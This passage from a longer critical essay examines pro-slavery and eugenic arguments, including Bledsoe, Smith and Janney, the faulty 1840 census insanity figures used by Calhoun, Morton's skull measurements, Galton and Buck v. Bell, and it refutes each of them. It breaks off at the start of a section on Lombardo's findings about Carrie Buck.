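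Fitzhugh and Hammond compared slavery and wage labour from the outside, as prosperous white men. People who had lived under both could compare them best. Slaves who escaped to the North mostly found poorly paid work, but very few went back. Lincoln remarks in his note on Ross that slavery is the only good thing that no man ever seeks for himself, and no Northern factory worker is known to have gone south to become a slave.

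### Bledsoe's list of fallacies

Albert Taylor Bledsoe, a professor of mathematics at the University of Virginia, instead went through the abolitionists' arguments, mainly Wayland's, and numbered the fallacies he found in them. He wrote in *Liberty and Slavery* that he chose Wayland because the popularity of Wayland's textbook, which had sold more than fifty thousand copies, made his errors dangerous.

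Some of Bledsoe's criticisms of Wayland were fair. Wayland had argued that a man who has a right to a thing once he has got it also has a right to the means of getting it, so a right to own slaves would include a right to sail to Africa, kill some of the people in a village and enslave the rest. Bledsoe replies in *Liberty and Slavery* that by this reasoning a man who has a right to his watch may steal watches from his neighbours, and a man who has a right to a wife may shoot his friend and marry the widow. He is correct that the principle is false as Wayland stated it.

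A small change repairs the argument. Whether a man has a right to a watch depends on how he and whoever sold it to him came by it, and a buyer has to return a stolen one. Most American slaves were descended from people captured in Africa, and since 1820 federal law had treated Americans who took part in that trade as pirates. Janney quotes John Wesley, the founder of Methodism, who wrote in 1774 that buyers of men were "exactly on a level with men-stealers." Smith defended the traders by saying they had only bought prisoners whom African kings would otherwise have killed. Wesley had already answered that the Europeans had induced the kings to make war on each other and sell the captives. Even if some prisoners did owe their lives to a slave trader, this gave nobody a right to own their grandchildren in Virginia.

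Bledsoe's example of the wife weakens his argument. A man may marry a woman only if she agrees, and Wayland objected to slavery because the slave had not agreed to it.

Wayland had also said that a right to hold slaves must include the right to do whatever is necessary to keep them, even to crush their minds and stupefy their consciences. In *Liberty and Slavery*, Bledsoe calls this a compound fallacy. Logically, a right to something does not carry a right to every means of keeping it. But Wayland had good reason to infer that slaveholders would use such means, because Southern legislatures had already made it a crime to teach slaves to read.

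Bledsoe also accused Wayland of begging the question by assuming that slavery injures the slave. It was reasonable to ask for evidence, and there was plenty. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery in Maryland, published his first autobiography in the same year as Wayland's letters. Bledsoe's own book ends with a chapter on the Fugitive Slave Law, which Congress would have had no reason to pass if slaves had been content to stay.

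Even if every fallacy Bledsoe listed had been real, the list would have shown only that Wayland argued badly. Bledsoe needed separate reasons for thinking slavery right, and he offered some from Scripture and the public good. But readers who had just seen him win several points against a famous moralist might not have examined those reasons closely.

### Smith's definition and Janney's reply

In August 1849 William A. Smith, the Methodist minister who was president of Randolph-Macon College in Virginia, gave a speech of five or six hours in the courthouse at Leesburg. He claimed that he had often asked the opponents of slavery to define it and that none of them could. He then supplied a definition of his own. He expanded it in lectures to his students, which he published in 1856 and in which he told them to free themselves from Thomas Jefferson's belief that slavery was sinful. The argument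 in the lectures runs as follows:

1. A system of slavery consists of masters and slaves, and nothing else is essential to it.
2. A master governs by his own will, and a slave is a person whom another's will governs.
3. So the principle of slavery is control by the will of another.
4. Every government controls people in this way, and without government there would be anarchy.
5. So the principle of slavery is right, and a particular system of slavery is right wherever circumstances call for it.

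Smith thought that the supposed unfitness of Africans for self-government supplied the circumstances that justified enslaving them. Unlike many defenders of slavery, he rejected the view that it was wrong in principle but unavoidable, because he believed no necessity could excuse a sin. If the principle were unjust, he said, Southerners ought to give up slavery whatever the consequences. His defence therefore depended on how he defined slavery.

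The argument goes wrong in its first two steps, where Smith identifies what all forms of slavery have in common and asks whether that is wrong in itself. A surgeon and a murderer may both cut people open with a knife, and cutting people open is not wrong in itself, but nobody would conclude that murder is right when circumstances call for it. The common feature Smith found was authority, which hardly anyone objected to, and his definition left out the selling of people, which was what opponents of slavery objected to.

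He also had to show that people can be slaves even if they consent, because citizens and employees often do. He points out that people call a man a slave to his passions even though he has given in to them willingly. But that is a figure of speech, since such a man has no owner who can sell him. His better example is the Hebrew servant in Exodus 21 who chooses to stay with his master, has his ear pierced with an awl and serves for ever. This man agreed to become a slave, but he is one because he cannot change his mind afterwards, whereas a citizen of Virginia could move to Ohio.

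Smith's definition implies that every citizen is partly a slave. He accepts this, calls the state the citizen's master, and describes a democratic republic as a mixture of slavery and liberty in about equal parts. According to Janney, Smith went further in the Leesburg speech, saying that wives are the slaves of their husbands, children of their parents, and that even the angels in heaven are slaves. Janney thought that stating these conclusions was enough. He also explained that a listener who unwarily grants the definition can be led by an ingenious chain of argument to an astounding conclusion.

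Janney then gave the definition Smith had asked for, taking it from the law of South Carolina, under which slaves were "chattels personal" in the hands of their owners. A chattel is a movable piece of property, such as a cow or a chair, so slavery is the condition of being held as one. Janney also listed what this meant in practice in the slave states. A slave could own nothing, could not legally marry, and could attend worship only with his master's consent and a white person present. The master could cancel any agreement the slave made, sell him at any time, and imprison him or punish him physically in any way that did not affect life or limb.

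The definition rightly excludes angels and citizens. Wives are a closer case. In most states in 1849, a married woman's earnings belonged to her husband, and she could not make contracts or sue in her own name, so Smith had some reason to mention wives. Her position was a reason to change marriage law, but she was not her husband's property, and he could not sell her or her children.

Smith could have objected that Janney was describing abuses. In the lectures, Smith says that a master who acts unjustly brings in a principle foreign to the system and is personally responsible for it. But the law Smith was defending allowed masters to sell a child away from its mother, so a master who did this was acting within the system.

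Janney also answered the rest of Smith's speech, including a joke against the Declaration of Independence that Smith had borrowed from Calhoun. The joke was that men are not created equal, because only infants are born, and even infants differ in strength and inheritance. Janney replied that the signers had explained in the same sentence that they meant equal rights to life, liberty and the pursuit of happiness, and that nobody took them to mean all infants were physically alike.

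Smith had called slavery a school in which God was preparing Africans to convert their own continent. Janney objected that the law kept people ignorant because they were slaves, while their ignorance was the reason given for enslaving them. He pointed out that slaves were supposedly too contented to leave, yet patrols had to stop them from running away. He added that Virginia banished free Black people who had been through this school as a nuisance, though Smith thought them fit to be missionaries. Smith had also said that field hands would ruin the colony in Liberia, and Janney asked how many more centuries of the same schooling they would need.

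Smith also argues in the lectures that slavery's growing strength shows it to be right. He says that most Americans, including many in the South, honestly believe slavery is wrong, yet it keeps growing stronger. He holds that a true belief, honestly held, must sooner or later change what people do. He concludes that this belief is false and that slavery rests on true principles that people hold without noticing. The profitability of cotton is a simpler explanation. Smith's reasoning would also justify drunkenness, since people have sincerely condemned it for centuries and gone on drinking.

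Smith published the lectures seven years after Janney's reply and kept his definition of slavery.

### The grand jury and Janney

Janney's first essay appeared in a Leesburg newspaper, the *Washingtonian*, on 10 August 1849. Eight days later the grand jury of Loudoun County accused him of publishing a work calculated to incite people of colour to rebel. According to the court record, transcribed in Lincoln Quakers' *Samuel McPherson Janney*, the information came from two of the jurors. Janney writes in *Memoirs of Samuel M. Janney* that the accusation was in an illegal form and the court would not try him on it.

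In November the grand jury accused him again over the same essay, this time of maintaining that owners had no right of property in their slaves, an offence in Virginia punishable by a heavy fine and imprisonment. The court summoned him to show why the prosecutor should not file a formal charge. He came ready to defend himself in March 1850, but the prosecutor had the case postponed until June.

Janney first defended himself with the definition he had used against Smith. He told the court that he had not denied that slaves were property. He had said twice that they were chattels in law, and that this was his main objection to the whole system. The grand jury had some grounds for its reading, because the essay also quoted Wesley as saying that no war or contract could give a man the kind of property in another that he has in his sheep. Janney answered that the law agreed with Wesley, since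 a master could slaughter his sheep but committed homicide if he killed his slave. He said he had quoted Wesley only to show a Methodist minister what Methodism required, and that the newspaper's editor had cut the sentence explaining this. This was a good legal defence, but his own view went further, since he plainly thought that no one had a moral right to own a slave.

He also argued that the Virginia constitution protected freedom of speech, the press and religion, and that opposition to slavery was part of the Quaker faith. He said judges should disregard a statute that violated the constitution, and cited a 1793 Virginia decision in which the judges had done so. Finally, he asked whether a native of the county could be forbidden to answer a visitor who had lectured there in favour of slavery.

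Most of the magistrates owned slaves. On 11 June 1850 they quashed the proceedings, and their chairman then lectured Janney on the need for great care with so delicate a subject. Janney does not record which of his arguments persuaded them. He had also signed a short statement, which Lincoln Quakers reproduce, in which he said he had not intended to break the state's laws. Afterwards he published his defence.

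Later accounts make the affair sound more dramatic. Loudoun History's *Loudoun County Courthouse Path to Freedom Justice and Racial Equality* (2019) reports that Janney was tried in 1850 for inciting slaves to revolt, but the court had set that accusation aside in 1849, and the second accusation never reached trial. Lincoln Quakers refer to an arrest, though the documents they show are the grand jury's accusation and a summons.

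Janney was a well-known teacher from a respected local family, and his tone was mild. Other Virginians could not count on the same treatment, and prosecutors kept bringing such charges. The Library of Virginia's *Hiram Bartee, Indictment for Abolitionism, Scott County, 1859* transcribes a court record from that December charging Bartee with helping a slave named Abraham to rebel and with unlawfully voicing opinions about the rights of slaves.

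## Race science and the 1840 census as evidence for slavery

In the 1840s defenders of slavery began to cite government tables. Anyone with a Bible could look up Stringfellow's verses, and anyone could argue with Smith's definition, but few readers could check these tables. Defenders also cited race science, which claimed to measure inborn differences of worth or ability between races. Both kinds of evidence seemed to turn a moral dispute into a question of fact.

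### What the returns appeared to show

The census of 1840 was the first to ask how many people were "insane and idiots," a category that combined mental illness with intellectual disability. Edward Jarvis, a Massachusetts physician with an interest in mental illness, worked out the rates from the printed returns in *Insanity among the Coloured Population of the Free States* (1844):

| | White people | Black people |
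|---|---|---|
| Free states | 1 in 995 | 1 in 144 |
| Slave states | 1 in 945 | 1 in 1,558 |

At first sight these figures made a strong case. White people had nearly the same rate in both regions, so neither climate nor a general difference in how officials counted seemed to explain why the Black rates differed by a factor of almost eleven. The obvious difference between the regions was slavery. In Maine, the most northerly state, the rate for Black people was 1 in 14.

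Jarvis believed the figures at first. He published an article about them in a Boston medical journal on 21 September 1842, according to the *List of Writings* in the edition of his autobiography. A 2020 Washington Post article, republished by IBW21, quotes him as praising slavery's "wonderful influence" on the moral faculties. He thought it spared people the dangers of directing their own lives. He had noticed that the census totals were too low, because he knew roughly how many insane people several states were supporting, but he assumed that errors in opposite directions would cancel out.

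In June 1843 the *Southern Literary Messenger*, a Richmond magazine, published a long article based on the 1840 census returns. According to the Library of Virginia (2020), its author predicted that general emancipation would eventually be fatal to the people it freed, and called slaves the happiest class on the continent.

### The patients at Worcester

By then Jarvis had changed his mind. He published his first doubts in November 1842 and a full refutation in January 1844. He had checked the state totals against the returns for each town. The returns for Worcester, Massachusetts, listed 133 insane Black people living at public expense, but he knew that these were the white patients of the state hospital.

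The census counted 8,669 Black residents in Massachusetts and listed 200 of them as insane, or 1 in 43. But 133 of the 200 were white patients recorded in the wrong column. Removing them leaves 67, or 1 in 129, a third of the reported rate. Adding them to the white count changes the white rate only from about 1 in 680 to 1 in 606.

Even 1 in 129 was far too high, because the figures for smaller towns had similar errors. The census recorded no Black residents in Scarboro, Maine, but six insane Black people. In Dresden, Maine, it recorded three Black residents and six insane Black people. Jarvis listed many such towns and called the census a "fallacious and self-condemning document."

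He later explained the mistake in his *Autobiography of Edward Jarvis*, which he dictated in 1873. The columns for insane white people and insane Black people were side by side on a long, crowded page, and a clerk had to follow the right one down from its heading. *The Valley of the Shadow* summarises the account of the historian Patricia Cline Cohen, who also blames the eighty-column form. She found that most of the insane Black people in the returns were listed in households where everyone else was white. William Weaver, the former naval officer who designed the form, had no statistical experience, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Superintendent of the Census William Augustus Weaver*.

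History News Network calls the affair a hoax. The word fits the later conduct of officials better than the count itself, since careless clerks would have made this kind of error by accident.

### Calhoun's letter

On 18 April 1844, three months after Jarvis's refutation, John C. Calhoun used the figures in a diplomatic letter. He was now secretary of state, and his department was responsible for the census. The United States had just signed a treaty to annex Texas, and the British government had said that it wanted to see slavery end there and everywhere else. Calhoun, in *Mr. Calhoun to Mr. Pakenham*, told the British minister in Washington that abolition would harm the people it was meant to help. He argued as follows:

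1. Wherever states have ended slavery, the condition of Black people has become worse, and wherever states have kept it, their condition has improved.
2. This has happened even in the North, where Black people are few and their neighbours take great interest in improving them.
3. In the South the two races are nearly equal in number and would fear and hate each other.
4. So emancipation in the South would be a calamity, above all for the slaves.

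To support the first premise, Calhoun counted 1 Black person in 96 in the free states as deaf, blind, insane or "idiot," against 1 in 672 in the slave states. When he added paupers and prisoners, the figures became 1 in 6 and 1 in 154.

Even without the errors Jarvis had found, the census could not support the premise that conditions had worsened over time, because no earlier census had counted the insane. It is also unclear how freedom could make people deaf. The comparison of paupers and prisoners is unfair even if every number is right. Planters usually fed and punished slaves at home, where no official counted them, because sending them to the poorhouse or to prison meant losing their work.

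The second premise does not account for the laws of the free states, most of which did not let Black men vote on the same terms as white men. Calhoun offered no evidence for the third and said that it could be "assumed as a maxim." Britain had freed the slaves in its Caribbean colonies in the 1830s, and although Black people far outnumbered white people there, no race war had followed.

The letter did Calhoun's cause some harm at first. David Tucker writes in his introduction to *Letter from John C. Calhoun to Richard Pakenham (1844)* that the letter's defence of slavery outraged its opponents, embarrassed moderates and helped to defeat the treaty in the Senate. But Congress annexed Texas by joint resolution the following year.

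### McCune Smith's memorial

Black New Yorkers held a mass meeting about Calhoun's letter and sent the Senate a petition written by James McCune Smith, a physician who had earned his medical degree in Glasgow because American colleges would not admit him. The New York *Tribune* printed the text in May 1844, and it survives under the title *Protest Against Racism*.

McCune Smith used the census's own figures to show that it had overcounted insane Black people. It listed 186 in 115 Northern towns where it recorded no Black residents. Adding cases from other towns with more insane Black people than Black residents, and the patients at Worcester, he identified 346 false cases out of 1,199. Without them, the rate of insanity was about 1 in 200, which he still thought much too high. He cited the head of Maine's asylum, who said the state had fewer than five insane Black people, while the census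 had counted 94.

He answered the claim about paupers with almshouse records from New York and Philadelphia. About 1 in 100 Black residents in those cities was a pauper, the same proportion as among white residents. The two cities held more than a sixth of all Black people in the free states, and since poverty was usually worst in large cities, the rate elsewhere was unlikely to be higher. If it was not higher, Calhoun's figure of 1 in 6 was impossible.

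McCune Smith also gave evidence that life in freedom was improving. In 1820, one in 21 Black New Yorkers and one in 17 Black Philadelphians died. By 1843, the yearly death rate in each city had fallen to one in 40. Free Black Northerners published seven newspapers and had 318 churches, nearly four times as many churches per person as eleven slaveholding cities had.

One of McCune Smith's comparisons was weak. He noted that 22.68 per cent of free Black people were over 36, against 15.49 per cent of slaves, and concluded that free Black people lived longer. But a fast-growing population has a larger share of children and therefore a smaller share of older people, however healthy its members are, and by his own account the slave population was growing faster.

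The memorial asked Congress to correct the census so that the head of the State Department might have "facts upon which to found his arguments."

### Weaver's defence

Former president John Quincy Adams, then a member of the House of Representatives, repeatedly raised the errors there and presented several petitions, including one that Jarvis had written for the American Statistical Association. Adams said the errors had brought the country close to war with Britain and Mexico. This was an exaggeration, since supporters of annexing Texas had many other reasons.

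Calhoun first replied that nobody had found any gross or material errors. When Congress insisted, he hired Weaver to investigate. Weaver had supervised the 1840 census himself, and he owned eight slaves in Virginia. According to the Library of Virginia, he reported in January 1845 on 79 places where the critics had found more insane Black people than Black residents. He showed that Jarvis had misread the figures in 11 of them and explained most of the rest by supposing that the insane were vagrants with no fixed home, but he admitted the mistake at Worcester.

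Vagrants do not explain the figures. The census law, which Jarvis printed in a footnote, required officials to count the insane among the people they had already included in the population, so a vagrant recorded as insane should also have appeared in the same town's population.

Weaver's main defence was the "compensation of errors." He said that mistakes were as likely on one side as on the other, so they would hardly affect the result. The same assumption had misled Jarvis in 1842, and it fails when one group is much larger than the other. If Black and white Northerners had the same true rate of insanity, the census total for the free states would imply about 10,600 insane white people and 190 insane Black people. If clerks put one in ten of these people in the wrong column, regardless of race, they would move about 1,060 white people into the Black column and only 19 Black people out of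 it. The Black column would then show about 1,230 insane people, close to the roughly 1,190 that the census reported.

This calculation shows that careless errors, made without bias, could have produced the whole Northern excess, though it does not prove that clerks erred at exactly that rate. The low figure for slaves probably had other causes. Officials relied on what owners told them, and Southern asylums admitted few slaves.

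The *Charleston Mercury* announced that Weaver had "utterly demolished" the critics. Calhoun told Congress in February 1845 that the census was generally correct and showed freedom would be a curse to the slaves.

### How long the claim lasted

Congress never corrected the returns, but it planned the next census with more care and took advice from Jarvis and other statisticians. The 1850 census recorded the name of every free person. One adviser, Lemuel Shattuck, wanted to record slaves by name too, but Southern legislators prevented it. The number of Black people recorded as insane in the North fell sharply in 1850, according to calculations in the article on IBW21.

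In 1853 Harriet Beecher Stowe, the author of *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, complained that defenders of slavery still triumphantly quoted the 1840 figures. Jarvis recalled a Georgian who agreed that the census was wrong but called it "too good a thing for our politicians to give up," because many of them had already prepared speeches on it.

In France the army physician Jean Boudin repeated the figures in a treatise on medical geography. He thought they showed that cold damaged the minds of Africans, since the reported rate was 1 in 2,117 in Georgia and 1 in 14 in Maine. Jarvis met him in Paris in 1860 and explained the mistake. Boudin, who had trusted the census because it was an official document, thanked him and promised to correct the next edition. Boudin's reading also exposes a gap in Calhoun's, because the same false numbers fit a theory about climate as well as one about slavery.

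Similar claims circulated after slavery ended. In 1895 J. W. Babcock, who ran South Carolina's state asylum, argued that emancipation had made insanity more common among Black Americans.

Some physicians went further and treated the wish for freedom as a disease. Samuel Cartwright, who practised in Louisiana, claimed in 1851 that slaves who ran away were suffering from "drapetomania," which he blamed partly on masters who treated slaves as their equals. He recommended whipping to prevent it. Cartwright assumed that a healthy slave would stay and took running away as a symptom, so no runaway could count as evidence against his theory. By the same reasoning, an American sailor who escaped captivity in Algiers would also have had the disease. Northern physicians mocked the theory, but it was popular in the South.

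### Skulls in Philadelphia and Heidelberg

Samuel George Morton, a Philadelphia physician, collected human skulls and measured how much they held. For *Crania Americana* (1839), he filled each skull with white pepper seed, then measured the seed's volume in a cylinder. His 52 "Caucasian" skulls averaged 87 cubic inches and his 29 "Ethiopian" skulls averaged 78. He later switched to lead shot because seed gave inconsistent results.

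Morton owned no plantation and seldom wrote about politics, which made him a useful authority. Josiah Nott, an Alabama physician, relied on him heavily in *Types of Mankind* (1854), which he wrote with George Gliddon, a former American vice-consul in Egypt. They argued, roughly, that larger skulls hold larger brains, that larger brains mean greater intelligence, and that nature had therefore made Black people inferior and fit to be ruled by others. Many Southern ministers rejected Nott's belief in separate creations because Genesis traces all people to Adam, so his science undermined Stringfellow's defence of slavery though it supported the same conclusion.

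Skulls do indicate brain size, but the inference from brain size to intelligence is weak. Larger people have larger brains on average, which is largely why men's brains are larger than women's. Morton's groups differed in height and in their proportions of men and women. The groups also overlapped widely. His smallest Caucasian skull held 75 cubic inches and his largest Ethiopian skull held 94, so the averages could not show which of two particular men had the larger brain.

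The German anatomist Friedrich Tiedemann had already studied the question in Heidelberg by filling skulls with millet seed and weighing it. In 1836 he reported in the journal of the Royal Society in London that African brains were on the whole as large as European ones, and he concluded that anatomy did not support slavery. He had looked mainly at the ranges, which were similar. Phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the shape of the head, soon calculated averages from his tables and found, correctly, that the European average in them was higher.

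Modern scholars have argued mostly about whether Morton's skull measurements were biased. Stephen Jay Gould claimed in 1978, and again in *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), that Morton had unconsciously skewed the results. When Morton changed from seed to shot, the average for African skulls rose by 5.4 cubic inches and the average for Caucasian skulls by only 1.8. Gould suggested that Morton had packed the seed more firmly into white skulls. In 2011 Jason Lewis and colleagues remeasured about 300 of the skulls and found few serious errors and no sign that the errors favoured white people. But they were checking Morton's shot measurements, which Gould had accepted as sound.

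Paul Wolff Mitchell helped to settle this in 2018, after he found Morton's unpublished seed measurements of individual skulls, which Gould had never seen. They did not support the charge that Morton had measured with bias. Mitchell also pointed out that Morton and Tiedemann had obtained very similar data. Morton ranked the races by their averages, and his work was used to defend slavery, while Tiedemann stressed the overlap between races, and his work was used to argue for abolition. Morton's bias lay in how he grouped the skulls and interpreted the measurements, so Gould was probably wrong about the seed measurements but right that Morton's beliefs shaped his science.

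### Douglass, Firmin and Boas

Frederick Douglass answered Morton, Nott and Gliddon in July 1854, in an address at Western Reserve College in Ohio called *The Claims of the Negro, Ethnologically Considered*. He observed that nearly all the Americans who believed the races had separate origins also believed that white people had a right to enslave Black people. This was a reason to suspect the theory but did not refute it, and he also objected to the evidence. He complained that the books printed the noblest European heads beside the most degraded African ones. In Ireland he had seen poor and badly fed people with the features that the books treated as African, and he concluded that hardship could produce them. He also argued, partly from his reading of their portraits, that the ancient Egyptians were related to other Africans, which scholars still dispute.

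He then said that none of this was essential. He asked what would follow if his opponents proved that Africans had a separate origin, and answered with Robert Burns's line "A man's a man for a' that."

Anténor Firmin, a Haitian lawyer and a member of the Anthropological Society of Paris, published *De l'égalité des races humaines* in 1885. He worked through the tables of the society's own anthropologists and found that a race near the top by one measurement could be near the bottom by another. If skull measurements ranked people by ability, the rankings should have agreed at least roughly. He also cited the achievements of Haitians, who had governed themselves since 1804. French anthropologists took little notice of the book.

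Franz Boas, a German-born anthropologist at Columbia University, had more influence. In an 1894 address he argued that the differences within each race were much greater than the differences between racial averages. Between 1908 and 1910 he and his assistants measured nearly 18,000 immigrants and their children in New York. Children born in America had differently shaped heads from children of the same groups born in Europe, so a trait that race scientists had treated as fixed seemed to respond to surroundings. Corey Sparks and Richard Jantz reanalysed the data in 2002 and judged this effect small compared with that of ancestry. In 2003 Clarence Gravlee and colleagues used the same data to defend Boas's main finding. Both could be right, because even a small change shows that head shape is not wholly fixed.

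Boas argued for equal citizenship without claiming that all groups had identical abilities. In *The Mind of Primitive Man* (1911) he allowed that Black Americans might produce somewhat fewer great men than white Americans, but insisted that they could fulfil the duties of citizens just as well.

### From a measurement to a right

Even if the 1840 census had been accurate, 143 of every 144 free Black Northerners would have been sane, and defenders of slavery would have been arguing for enslaving all 144 because one was ill. A higher rate of insanity is a reason to build hospitals and find out what is making people ill, and enslaving them would not treat the illness.

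The argument would also justify enslaving white Southerners, because the same returns showed a higher rate of insanity among them (1 in 945) than among Black Southerners (1 in 1,558).

The argument from skull measurements has the same defect. To get from "this group has smaller brains on average" to "we may own its members," a writer needs a further premise, that people with larger brains may own people with smaller ones. No measurement can establish that premise, and hardly anyone would accept it for himself, since, as Lincoln argued about intellect, it would let anyone with a larger brain enslave him. Restricting the premise to group averages does not help, because a man with a skull of 94 cubic inches could then be owned by a man with one of 75, even though any reason for thinking skull size matters would favour the slave.

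In *Notes on the State of Virginia*, Thomas Jefferson wrote that he suspected Black people were inferior in reason. In 1809 he told the French bishop Henri Grégoire, who had sent him a book about the achievements of Black writers, that he would be glad to see this doubt refuted. But he also wrote that their talents, whatever they were, were no measure of their rights, because Isaac Newton's superior understanding had not made him "lord of the person or property of others." Jefferson continued to own slaves until he died in 1826.

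## Eugenics and the argument from heredity and public welfare

Calhoun and Nott had used numbers to rank races. Francis Galton used them to rank families within one nation, starting with *Hereditary Genius* in 1869. By the 1920s his American followers were asking which families the state should prevent from having children. They argued roughly as follows:

1. People inherit ability and defect from their parents.
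2. People with inherited defects, the "unfit," have more children than others, so each generation is worse than the last.
3. The state may restrict a person's liberty for the public welfare.
4. So the state may sterilise the unfit.

Each premise is partly true. Huntington's disease passes from parent to child, poor couples in 1900 had more children than rich ones, and nearly everyone accepts that a government may sometimes restrict liberty. The argument also requires that sterilising these people would make defects much rarer, a premise its supporters often left unstated.

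### Galton's lecture and its first critics

Galton explained his programme in *Eugenics* (Galton, 1904), a lecture to the Sociological Society in London on 16 May 1904. His proposals were modest. He wanted learned societies to study heredity, collect records of large families whose children had done well, and spread the results until people came to disapprove of unsuitable marriages. He did not mention sterilisation, and he warned that hasty action would discredit the science. But he also wanted eugenics to enter the national conscience "like a new religion."

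Galton knew that people disagree about what makes a good person, and he tried to avoid the problem with a fable. A philosophical sparrow collects the opinions of the animals in a zoo. They cannot agree about morals, since some of them eat the others, but they all agree that it is better to be healthy than sick and vigorous than weak. Galton concluded that eugenics could leave morals aside and aim for the best specimens of each class. The fable supports his case for health, but his own list of good qualities also includes manliness and a courteous disposition. He also wanted the "useful classes" to have more than their share of children, though the animals in his fable would not have agreed about which of them were useful.

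Benjamin Kidd, a writer on social evolution, objected that a good individual and a good society are different things. If bees had practised eugenics, he said, they would have condemned the queen for doing nothing but breed. He added that some reformers seemed willing to put people who fell below their standards into lethal chambers. Galton replied that he did not consider Kidd's points important.

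Two psychiatrists attacked the premise about heredity. Henry Maudsley pointed out that none of Shakespeare's brothers distinguished himself, though they had the same parents. Charles Mercier said that the laws of heredity were so obscure that in practice they worked like a lucky dip. The zoologist W. F. R. Weldon replied that statistics did not have to explain a Shakespeare to show what percentage of children from a certain kind of marriage would be exceptional. This is a good answer for a population, but Mercier's objection still holds against sterilisation laws, because they have to pick out particular people.

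Other speakers thought that Galton had mistaken the effects of upbringing for heredity. H. G. Wells, the novelist, suggested that the sons of judges became judges because they knew how to get on in the profession. Robert Hutchison, a physician, said that if he could control what children ate, he would guarantee a satisfactory race. Leslie Mackenzie, a Scottish public health officer, pointed out that people had long believed tuberculosis was hereditary, which gave patients little reason to look for a cure.

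Galton complained that the first two critics seemed to be living forty years ago, and told Hutchison that babies, dogs and horses plainly differ by nature. They do, but this does not show how much of the difference between a judge's son and a docker's son comes from nature.

People could doubt the evidence for eugenics and still support the programme. Wells thought Galton's work on eminent families was premature but still said that the way to improve the human stock was to sterilise failures. George Bernard Shaw went further than Galton and said that only a eugenic religion could save civilisation.

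### The family studies

American eugenicists published studies that seemed to supply the missing evidence. Allen, a historian of biology, writes in *Eugenics and Modern Biology* that eugenics in this period rested on the idea that genes control most human traits, including alcoholism and pauperism. Henry Goddard, a psychologist at a New Jersey school for children with intellectual disabilities, published the most famous study, *The Kallikak Family*, in 1912. He traced a Revolutionary War soldier's descendants by two women, a barmaid and his wife, and reported that the barmaid's line was full of feeble-minded people while the wife's was respectable. Goddard's assistant had judged many of the descendants from brief visits or, if they were dead, from neighbours' memories. The two lines had also grown up in very different homes, so poverty and poor schooling could have produced much of the pattern.

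Some studies also exaggerated the share of affected children by leaving out families that had none. *A Statistical Viewpoint on the Testing of Historical Hypotheses* (Paul, 2001) describes how the statistician David Heron found in 1913 that American eugenicists had analysed some families only if at least one child was mentally defective. Suppose 16 couples have two children each, and each child has a one in four chance of having some trait. On average, 8 of the 32 children, or 25 per cent, will have it, and nine couples will have no affected child. A researcher who leaves out those nine couples will find 8 affected children among 14, or 57 per cent.

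"Feeble-mindedness" covered conditions with many different causes, some hereditary and some not, as the British psychiatrist Lionel Penrose found in a 1938 study of 1,280 patients. Even a hereditary condition may be treatable. People who inherit phenylketonuria cannot process a substance found in most protein, and without treatment they usually become severely disabled. Since the 1950s doctors have largely prevented this with a special diet.

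### Whether the unfit had more children

Archdall Reid, a physician at Galton's lecture, accepted that the upper classes had fewer children but thought this was mostly because they knew about contraception. He said the same knowledge was spreading to the poor, so their birth rate was falling too. Mackenzie objected that the classes with the highest incomes might not be the biologically superior ones.

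If intelligence were in hereditary decline, as eugenicists claimed, average scores should have fallen. Researchers tested nearly every eleven-year-old in Scotland in 1932 and again in 1947, and the average score rose slightly. A eugenicist could reply that better food and schooling had hidden the decline, and the surveys could not rule this out. But in that case, food and schooling had more than offset it.

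In 1962 three American researchers, Higgins, Reed and Reed, found another fault in the evidence that less intelligent people had more children. Earlier studies had tested schoolchildren and asked how many brothers and sisters they had. This left out everyone in the previous generation who had no children, and people with very low scores were especially likely to have none. Once the researchers included childless people, the less intelligent no longer appeared to have more children.

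### Holmes on soldiers and vaccines

In March 1924 Virginia passed a law allowing the superintendents of certain state institutions to sterilise inmates with hereditary insanity or "imbecility." The State Colony for Epileptics and Feeble-Minded chose an eighteen-year-old inmate, Carrie Buck, for a test case. The Supreme Court upheld the law by eight votes to one in *Buck v. Bell* on 2 May 1927, and Holmes (1927) made the main argument in only a paragraph or so.

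Holmes accepted the Virginia court's finding that Buck was likely to have "socially inadequate" children with the same defect, saying that the Supreme Court could not rule as a matter of law that such grounds did not exist. He argued that since the nation sometimes calls on its best citizens for their lives, it would be strange if it could not ask a smaller sacrifice of those who "already sap the strength of the State." He also held that the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover cutting the Fallopian tubes. The opinion became famous for his sentence about Buck, her mother and her daughter, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough."

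Holmes, whom Confederate troops had wounded three times in the Civil War, naturally compared sterilisation with military service. He reasoned that if the state may demand a life, it may surely demand an operation. But a power to impose a large burden for one reason does not include a power to impose smaller burdens for any reason. A court that may imprison a murderer for life may not imprison an innocent man for a week. If anything justifies conscription, it is an enemy the country cannot otherwise resist, and a draft is supposed to fall on everyone of a certain age who is fit to serve. Holmes's argument would also let Virginia sterilise healthy taxpayers in a year when it was short of schools.

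The comparison with vaccination is closer, because it concerns medicine and public health. In the case Holmes cited, *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the state fined a man five dollars for refusing a smallpox vaccination during an outbreak, but did not vaccinate him by force. The vaccine would have protected him as well as his neighbours, and the requirement applied to adults throughout the city. Smallpox spreads from person to person, and doctors could show that the vaccine worked. Virginia surgically and permanently sterilized people. The operation did nothing for their health, it was imposed only on inmates, and the danger it was supposed to prevent was a guess about people who did not yet exist.

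Holmes set no limit on the principle that the state may interfere with someone's body to protect other people. Stated so broadly, the principle would allow almost any operation that a legislature thought useful. This weakens the possible defense that the principle matters more than the details, and that Buck's case differs from vaccination only in degree.

He also claimed that the people sterilised often did not feel the operation was a sacrifice. The Colony sterilised Carrie's younger sister, Doris, in 1928 and told her it was removing her appendix. She and her husband tried for years to have children, and she wept when she learned, at nearly seventy, why they could not.

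Buck's lawyer had objected that the law covered only people in institutions and left out many more outside. Holmes called this the usual last resort of constitutional arguments and replied that a state may begin with the cases it can reach. That reasoning is often fair, but people were often in the Colony rather than outside it because a family or an official had wanted to be rid of them, which had little to do with heredity.

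### What Lombardo found about Carrie Buck

Holmes took his facts from a trial at which nobody disputed them. Lombardo (1985), in *Three Generations, No Imbeciles*, examined the court record, school registers, private letters and the Colony's minutes, and found that most of those facts were wrong.

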